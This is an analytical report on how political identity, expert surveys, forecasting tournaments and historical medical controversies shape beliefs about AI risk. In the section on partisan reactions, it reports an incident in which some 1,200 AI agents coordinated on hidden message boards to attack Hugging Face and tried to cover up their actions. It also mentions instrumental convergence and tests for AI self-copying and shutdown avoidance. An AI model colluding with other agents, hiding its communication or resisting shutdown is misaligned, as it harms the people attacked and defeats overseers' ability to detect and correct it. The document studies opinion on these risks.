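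Views about AI's effect on jobs and prices seem more political than general worry about AI. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and sorted them into four types by how they expected AI to affect the economy. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these types closely matched political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers retrain. But Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This difference may exist because voters have argued for decades about who gains and loses from economic change, but much less about whether machines will escape control.

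Climate change remains far more divisive. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called it a major threat, a gap more than twice as large as any in the table. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* also found Democrats more worried than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry it asked about, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

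### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Political leaders could widen these gaps by telling supporters what to think. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, President Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying the world was a hoax. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called it "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia "or the Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. He also described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

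Trump blamed Democrats for stoking panic about AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) says that this turned a long and complicated debate into one more partisan grievance, and that Trump saw the AI boom as his own achievement. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

Trump's posts count as dismissal under this report's definition because they did not address the evidence that AI systems had escaped their developers' control. He asked why AI companies would want rules that could bankrupt them, which is a fair question about motives. His other main argument was that America could not risk losing the race with China. That is a reason not to slow down, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Solution aversion would lead someone to confuse the two, though a politician may also do so deliberately.

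The left-wing magazine The Nation published the opposite accusation on the same day. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) lists incidents from the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face, in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated on hidden message boards and tried to cover up their actions. Three days earlier, the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That? had published *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026), whose summary reads "Hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday."

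A progressive magazine and a climate-sceptic website thus took the sides one would expect from the climate debate, but Worrall's one-line objection is reasonable. The attack is more likely if developers cannot control advanced AI than if they can, so it should raise anyone's estimate of the danger, but it is far from extinction. Calling someone a "denier" also invokes the authority of climate science, where researchers have decades of measurements and agree almost unanimously. The word fits someone who ignores the incidents better than someone who has studied them and still doubts that AI will kill everyone.

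Over the next two months, Trump went from denying AI's danger to accepting that there were risks to manage, though his opposition to strict rules hardly changed. By early October he had hosted technology executives at a summit, where he argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. In early November, Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

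### Did followers move with their leaders?

A leader's change of position can help show whether supporters hold a view out of loyalty or for other reasons. If Republicans doubt AI risk because they have always disliked regulation, their views should stay the same when Trump's change, whereas loyalty should lead them to follow him.

Republican voters did not immediately follow Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, just after the "hoax" posts, found that 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, while 18 per cent put innovation first. Although 77 per cent approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent were unsure about it. Many evidently did not know which position party loyalty required. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan,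 2026) cites polling from that week in which 47 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres, so the backlash was not confined to Democrats.

Republican opinion showed signs of shifting later in the month. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 66 per cent in early summer and about half by late September. But it had already fallen to 56 per cent in July, well before the posts, and the September figure comes from a different pollster with a different sample. Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start, so his supporters may have been gradually adopting his view for months, or they may have changed their minds for other reasons.

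Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) offers a more direct comparison because the same pollster asked the question repeatedly. Among Republicans, the share with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable view was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October. The October rebound looks like loyalty to Trump, but the figure for all Americans also rose by 10 points. If Republicans made up two fifths of the sample, the figure for everyone else must have risen by about 6 points, and few of those people take their opinions from Trump. Each survey included around 400 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a change of up to about 14 points.

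YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Nearly all of the new gap came from liberals becoming more worried, so conservatives' recent loyalty to Trump cannot be its main cause.

Liberals may have responded to three years of evidence that conservatives discounted. They may also have turned against AI because its best-known executives had grown close to Trump, in which case group identity made them more worried. The polls cannot separate these explanations, and both could easily have influenced the same person.

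Fixed values do not explain every change in opinion well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. People's basic attitudes to regulation rarely reverse in a few years, but control of the government had changed. Since it is sensible to trust a regulator more or less depending on who runs it, party loyalty and honest judgement would both lead to this shift.

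An experiment would be a better guide than more polls. Researchers could show one group of Republicans Trump's "hoax" post, another his remark about guardrails and a third neither, and then ask all of them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A difference between the groups would show that his words affect these beliefs, although some participants might be persuaded because they consider him well informed. Running the same experiment on Democrats with statements by their own leaders would show whether the effect is limited to one party.

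Trump may also have been following the voters, which the midterm elections gave him good reason to do. By the end of September, 91 per cent of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll said guardrails for AI were important, so most of the public already agreed when he accepted them in November. Between those dates, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) described a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations, and two thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

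## How expert opinion on AI forms and changes

No profession studies the future of AI the way cardiologists study the heart, so someone who distrusts both politicians and company executives on AI has no obvious group of experts to turn to instead. An engineer who trains language models knows how they work, but may never have considered what an army or a bank would do with them. An economist knows how long factories took to adopt electric motors, but may not know what the latest models can do. A safety researcher has thought hard about how AI might escape human control, but probably entered the field because the danger already seemed serious.

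Superforecasters qualify by the accuracy of their past forecasts, whatever the subject. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them finished a year in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting website. Those questions were about geopolitics, and most were resolved soon enough to be scored, but nobody can build a similar record on human extinction.

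Expert forecasts about AI depend heavily on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Forecasts also differed by region in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, where respondents from Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74.

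People can therefore find experts to support the view they want to hold, quoting superforecasters for reassurance or safety researchers to raise the alarm. Choosing which experts to rely on before learning their views helps, just as it helps to decide how good a test an exam is before an AI system takes it.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They asked separately when machines would be able to do every task, and every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecasts gave each an even chance. The last column gives the median probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

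| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for "every task" hardly moved, as one would expect if AI had progressed about as fast as forecasters expected. In the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years closer. One year is too short for younger researchers to have replaced older ones, so many people must have changed their minds, unless the two samples differed a lot. They did differ somewhat, because the 2023 survey drew on researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and the 2022 survey drew on only two.

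The dates also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, the forecast date for "every occupation" was 69 years later than the one for "every task", although an occupation consists of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers. Perhaps those asked about occupations thought of nurses and plumbers, while those asked about tasks thought of things computers already do.

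Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is worded. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Others answered a version that mentioned humans' inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster caused that way can't be more likely than one from any AI-related cause. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Critics who call 5 per cent far too high or far too low are disputing a figure that was twice as high when the question named a cause.

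Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. Suppose that 20 per cent of researchers are very worried about AI, and that a quarter of them reply but only one in eight of the others do. The response rate would be 15 per cent, as in 2023, and a third of the replies would come from very worried people. This bias could distort the level of worry in any one survey, but it is less likely to explain a sudden change between two surveys, because the same kind of person would have been keen to reply both times.

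The expected date of powerful AI moved much closer in 2023, but the median risk estimate did not change. This is curious, because an earlier date leaves less time to make AI safe. Some respondents may have thought that the extra attention to safety made up for the lost time. Others may use 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case they would give the same figure even after a good deal of new evidence.

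### Experts who had not heard the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree about the danger of AI by asking how much they knew about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements.

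Field asked respondents how well they knew the term *scalable oversight*, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Field also asked whether they agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among respondents who knew the term at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

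That is plausible, because the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on isn't obvious. Someone who has never met it will naturally think of a machine like a laptop, which can simply be switched off. Of these experts, 63 per cent had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, the technical term for the argument, or knew only the name, though some may have met the argument without the term.

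The evidence is weaker than the two percentages suggest, though. Only 23 per cent of respondents, about 26 people at most, knew scalable oversight fairly well, so the 15 per cent represents three or four of them. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that belief, and most of the disagreement must have other sources.

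Selection probably explains part of the gap. Safety researchers know the term from their work, and their average response to the off-switch statement was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. Suppose 20 respondents knew the term, three of them agreed with the statement, and seven of those who disagreed were safety researchers. Without those seven, 3 out of 13 would have agreed, or 23 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 18.

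The causation could also run the other way, since a researcher who finds the subject silly will not read about it. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could reply that they worry because they don't build AI themselves.

Field did try an experiment in which participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a neutral magazine article, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, whichever passage they read. This is only weak evidence that ignorance isn't the whole problem, because each warning took under five minutes to read and only 87 people completed the second set of ratings, about 22 for each passage. A better experiment would pay randomly chosen researchers to take a proper course in AI safety, and pay others to take a course in something else.

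People who earn their living by building AI have the most obvious motive to believe that an off switch will always work. In Field's survey, those in industry agreed with the statement slightly less than academics did (2.71 against 2.93), but agreed slightly more that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27). With so few people from industry, neither difference means much, and together they don't form the pattern expected from a financial motive.

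### A tournament with arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, wanted to know whether experts who disagree about existential risks could persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how it recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022 to forecast in four stages over four months. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning before settling on an answer. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

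The AI specialists and the superforecasters did not change each other's minds much. The specialists ended by putting the chance of extinction by AI at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters at 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

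This resembles the columnist in the toy model of wishful thinking, who loses little from an error that nobody will discover for decades. Unusually, researchers here suspect the people giving the warnings of bias. But an honest believer in AI risk would make the same forecasts. Someone who expects a dam to burst once the reservoir is full will predict a disaster in ten years and nothing unusual this winter. The believers' overestimate of other people's worry is better evidence of bias, because they were wrong about it. However, people commonly assume that others think as they do, and they can make that mistake without wanting anything to be true.

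### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three measures are standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
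| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The usual measure for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

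Both groups did very badly, but the Brier score understates the difference between them. The experts had thought the result nearly four times as probable as the superforecasters had, so it should make a reader trust the experts' view of AI progress more. If the four outcomes had been independent, they would together have been about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the evidence still favours the experts, but much less strongly than that figure suggests.

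A single wrong forecast can't show that the superforecasters didn't want machines to be good at mathematics. Events that a careful forecaster considers 2.3 per cent likely should happen about once in 43 times, so this miss could have been chance. Four misses in the same direction do suggest that something was wrong with the forecasts, but it could have been an ordinary mistake, such as relying too heavily on the rule that the world changes slowly.

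That rule usually works for forecasters, and it helped the superforecasters elsewhere in the tournament. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but the superforecasters were closer because they expected less change. A general habit of expecting little change would explain why they did worse than the experts on AI and better on hydrogen, whereas a wish for AI to fail would explain only the AI result.

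The experts' own forecasting error is also hard to attribute to a motive. They put the chance of a gold medal at 8.6 per cent, although many people who work on AI have reason to hope that it succeeds. Detecting a motive would require forecasters with different stakes in the same result. For instance, professional mathematicians and translators could each forecast AI's progress in both mathematics and translation.

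Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The tournament therefore gives little reason to prefer either estimate, 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent. Being wrong about the Olympiad should have made the superforecasters less confident in their forecasts of AI's capabilities, but a forecaster could expect very capable AI and still think that people will keep control of it.

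### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, suggested by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's charitable funder.

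At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. A catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The debate caused little of even that small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

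These sceptics were not dismissing the danger in the sense used in this report. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also expected AI to become highly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, compared with 88 per cent for the worried group.

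The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI, and that society would respond to the danger better than the worried group expected. They gave a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The worried group gave 40 per cent. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

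Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about economic effects and most advances in AI capability were even weaker cruxes. This helps explain why the sceptics' estimates of extinction risk need not rise each time AI solves a famous problem, since they had already assumed that it would become very capable.

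FRI traces much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group focused on how less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted a demonstration.

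Both starting points are reasonable, and neither group could show that the other's was wrong. FRI mentions motivated reasoning as one of several possible influences, but the project did not test for it. The worried participants might have found it painful to decide that their careers were based on a mistake, and the superforecasters might have disliked giving up a rule that had earned them their reputations. But two people without these feelings could have started from the same two observations and disagreed just as much.

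### Where forecasts stood in 2026

FRI now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked them about AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

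These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Half of the remaining 80 per cent falls by 2050, so the overall chance by then is only 40 per cent. Experts also gave a 75 per cent chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2065, which works out to 60 per cent overall. Roughly, then, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

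The two surveys also don't show that experts have become more doubtful since 2023, when AI researchers said 2047, because they defined the achievement differently and asked different kinds of people. The wording of an earlier question to this panel drew criticism. It asked panellists to predict which of three scenarios their colleagues would choose in 2030 as the closest to what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* report, as one critic's title called it, was that panellists could not choose "none of these". After further criticism, the institute revised how it described the answers, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

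In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

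The superforecasters, who had been more surprised by AI's progress, changed their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, and the gap between the two groups halved. In 2022 the superforecasters were more doubtful about AI's capabilities, but they now give slightly earlier dates than the experts. People attached to the idea that AI is weak would have been slower to give it up. However, three quarters of the panellists changed their estimates by less than one point either way.

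Even these forecasters may be too cautious. They predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

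People who forecast AI for a living have revised their timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individuals who have published several dates for human-level AI. They generally moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it closer. These people chose to publish their forecasts, so they may not be typical. Still, someone determined to believe that AI is imminent, or that it will fail, would probably not revise their forecast in both directions in response to news.

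### The view from inside a laboratory

The people who see the most of AI also have the most to gain from it. In August 2026 Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to the American public and to staff at Anthropic. Among the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports 10,980 adult respondents and 1,334 staff respondents. The average American worker expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their work by 2030, compared with 75 per cent for the average Anthropic staff member.

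The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But the groups disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how much time it would save, which Sacher and colleagues attribute to different experience of the technology. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 per cent said it cut the time for a task by three quarters or more, compared with 59 per cent at Anthropic.

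Staff may know something that the public doesn't, because they use models before anyone else and can watch the next ones improve. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and once there they have a financial reason to go on expecting it. All three explanations predict the same answers. Comparing new staff with people who have accepted a job but not yet started would help separate the effect of inside experience, because both groups would share the enthusiasm and the stake in the company. Dated forecasts will also help if someone keeps the answers until 2030 and checks them.

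The survey also made the public look a little more decided than it was, because the analysis left out people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 per cent of the public depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 Americans in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 per cent.

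### When evidence should bring people together

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot agree to disagree if they start with the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have *common knowledge* of each other's probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Under these conditions their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

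Another person's opinion is itself evidence. Suppose two engineers inspect different parts of a bridge, and one puts the chance of collapse at 5 per cent and the other at 60. If each considers the other honest and competent, the first should infer that the second saw something bad, and the second should infer that the first saw something reassuring. They will keep revising their estimates until they agree.

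The forecasters in FRI's projects knew roughly what the other side thought and kept their own views, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed, though the theorem doesn't show which. They may have reasoned badly, perhaps because of a motive, or they may have started with different priors or doubted each other's judgement.

Different priors alone can keep people in disagreement for a long time. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and a worried expert puts it at 20 per cent, as at the end of the adversarial collaboration. Both then see evidence that they consider ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic moves to about 1.2 per cent and the expert to about 71 per cent. They agree completely about the strength of the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points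 to 70, and an observer would probably conclude that the sceptic was refusing to listen.

More evidence would eventually bring the sceptic and the expert together. After four such independent pieces, the sceptic would be at about 92 per cent and the expert above 99. Reassuring evidence would work faster, because a single piece with a ratio of one to ten would take the expert from 20 per cent to about 2.4. For claims about what AI can do now, independent evidence arrives every month, so people who still disagree after looking at it have less and less excuse. For extinction, we may not get four pieces of evidence that strong before the matter is settled.

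Distrust is harder to overcome because more evidence from the same source may not help. Suppose two people both start at 50 per cent on a claim about AI and watch one company give ten successful demonstrations. The first treats the demonstrations as independent, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and ends above 99.9 per cent. The second thinks that a company able to stage one misleading demonstration could stage ten, so she counts them all as one, reaches 67 per cent, and would not change her estimate after an eleventh.

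Many Americans start from a position like hers. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 of them in late 2025, and Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. The question did not cover trust in companies' test results, but people who doubt a company's decisions will often doubt its results too. That is one reason a finding by an outside organisation such as METR was among the few things that both sides of the adversarial collaboration said would shift their views.

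Another was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important news, as Aumann's engineers do. This works well when the colleagues are examining the evidence themselves. But if ten researchers each revise their estimate because the other nine seem to be doing so, an eleventh who treats their revisions as ten independent pieces of evidence will be badly misled. Opinion in a field can then stay the same for years because researchers reassure one another, and shift quickly once a few respected people change their minds.

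## How medicine accepted or resisted earlier findings

Nobody knows yet who is right about the long-term risks of AI, so it is hard to say whether experts are changing their minds too slowly. In medicine, evidence eventually settled many disputes, so we can compare what doctors believed at the time with what turned out to be true. Famous cases can mislead, though, because people remember the doctors who rejected a correct idea and forget the many who rejected a wrong one.

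### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students staffed the first, and midwives staffed the second. A journal notice from 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, reports that deaths from childbed fever, an infection after birth, were about equal in the two clinics until the government separated the male students from the midwives in 1839. Within a few years, far more women were dying in the first clinic. An official commission in 1846 blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*.

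Ignaz Semmelweis, a young Hungarian doctor in the first clinic, found these explanations inadequate. He had women give birth on their sides, as the midwives did, but just as many died. Then, in early 1847, his friend Jakob Kolletschka died from a cut he got during an autopsy, with symptoms much like those of childbed fever. Unlike the midwives, medical students often came to the maternity ward straight from dissecting corpses. Semmelweis concluded that the students carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and in mid-May 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

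Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, chart the steep fall in deaths that followed, using the statistics Semmelweis later published. His yearly figures for the share of mothers who died were:

| Year | First clinic (doctors and students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Semmelweis had strong evidence for his theory that handwashing prevented childbed fever, because the gap in death rates between two clinics in the same hospital disappeared once the medical students washed their hands. Yet many leading obstetricians rejected the theory, and Semmelweis lost his post in 1849. People now use the term "Semmelweis reflex" for the automatic rejection of evidence that contradicts established beliefs.

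Doctors' resistance to Semmelweis is usually explained by wounded pride, since accepting his finding meant accepting that they had been killing their patients. Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic, also seems to have felt threatened by younger colleagues, and Semmelweis did not get the two-year extension that other assistants received. Semmelweis's best-known supporters in Vienna were a pathologist, a skin specialist and a general physician, none of them an obstetrician. Wounded pride among obstetricians could explain that pattern, but these supporters were also his friends and had seen his results first-hand.

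The other explanation is that Semmelweis could not say what the particles were or how they caused a fever. Germ theory was about twenty years away, and most doctors thought that childbed fever had many causes. He also presented his case badly. *Ignaz Semmelweis*, which blames both his surroundings and his intransigence, explains that he was so hurt by his treatment that he refused to publish. Friends publicized his findings but did not mention that infection could come from living patients as well as corpses, so a doctor who saw childbed fever in a hospital that did no autopsies could reasonably have concluded that Semmelweis was wrong. Others needed less persuading. The 1852 notice called the evidence "overwhelming" and described doctors carrying the disease from patient to patient.

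Later events give the second explanation some support. Carl Braun, four years younger than Semmelweis, took over his job in 1849 and Klein's in 1856, and he too rejected the theory. But in 1862 Braun advised an assistant to study airborne organisms as a possible source of the fever. Obstetricians widely adopted antiseptic methods only after Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister had made germs a familiar cause of disease, though the finding that doctors' hands killed women was still just as unflattering. Guilt may still have mattered in the 1840s. In Kunda's terms, it would have made doctors want to reject the finding, and the lack of a mechanism would have given them a respectable justification.

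### Bacteria in the stomach

Before the 1980s, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* quotes the rule they followed, "no acid-no ulcer". Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, but most doctors believed germs could not survive there. An American study reported in 1954 found no such bacteria in 1,180 stomach samples, and *Helicobacter pylori Infection* says that enthusiasm for the subject then declined. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* disputes how much that study mattered. It uses a computer analysis of earlier publications to argue that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation by 1954.

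The Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in 1979 and went on to study it with Barry Marshall, a young doctor. They reported the discovery in 1983 and a year later proposed that the bacterium caused inflammation of the stomach and probably ulcers. Marshall then swallowed a culture of it and became ill. *Publish or perish* repeats the popular version of the story, in which "Nobody believed them."

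Medicine's resistance to the idea that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers has been exaggerated. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* describes great scepticism in 1984 but acceptance "within a few years", and Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan (2013), in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*, recall that the discovery caused excitement. Doctors also had good reasons for doubt. When Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium, he developed inflammation but no ulcer, and most people who carry it never get one. The bacteria might also have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged.

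Researchers could settle this by killing the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers came back. In a double-blind trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21 per cent of patients whose infection had cleared and 84 per cent of those whose infection persisted. Other teams got similar results. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

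The consensus therefore took eleven years from the first report, but only six from a good trial. That is reasonably quick, since each new trial had to recruit patients and then follow them for about a year. Many people also had money at stake, which may have slowed the change but did not stop it. Acid-reducing drugs were among the best-selling drugs in the world because patients' ulcers kept returning and they took the drugs for years, whereas a course of antibiotics lasted a week or two.

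### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists and psychiatrists resisted another finding for much longer. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas that combined the same facts. Such a formula can be very crude. In a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, a sociologist counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Meehl found about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas, and clinicians did not convincingly win any of them. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas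 with "hostility and disbelief".

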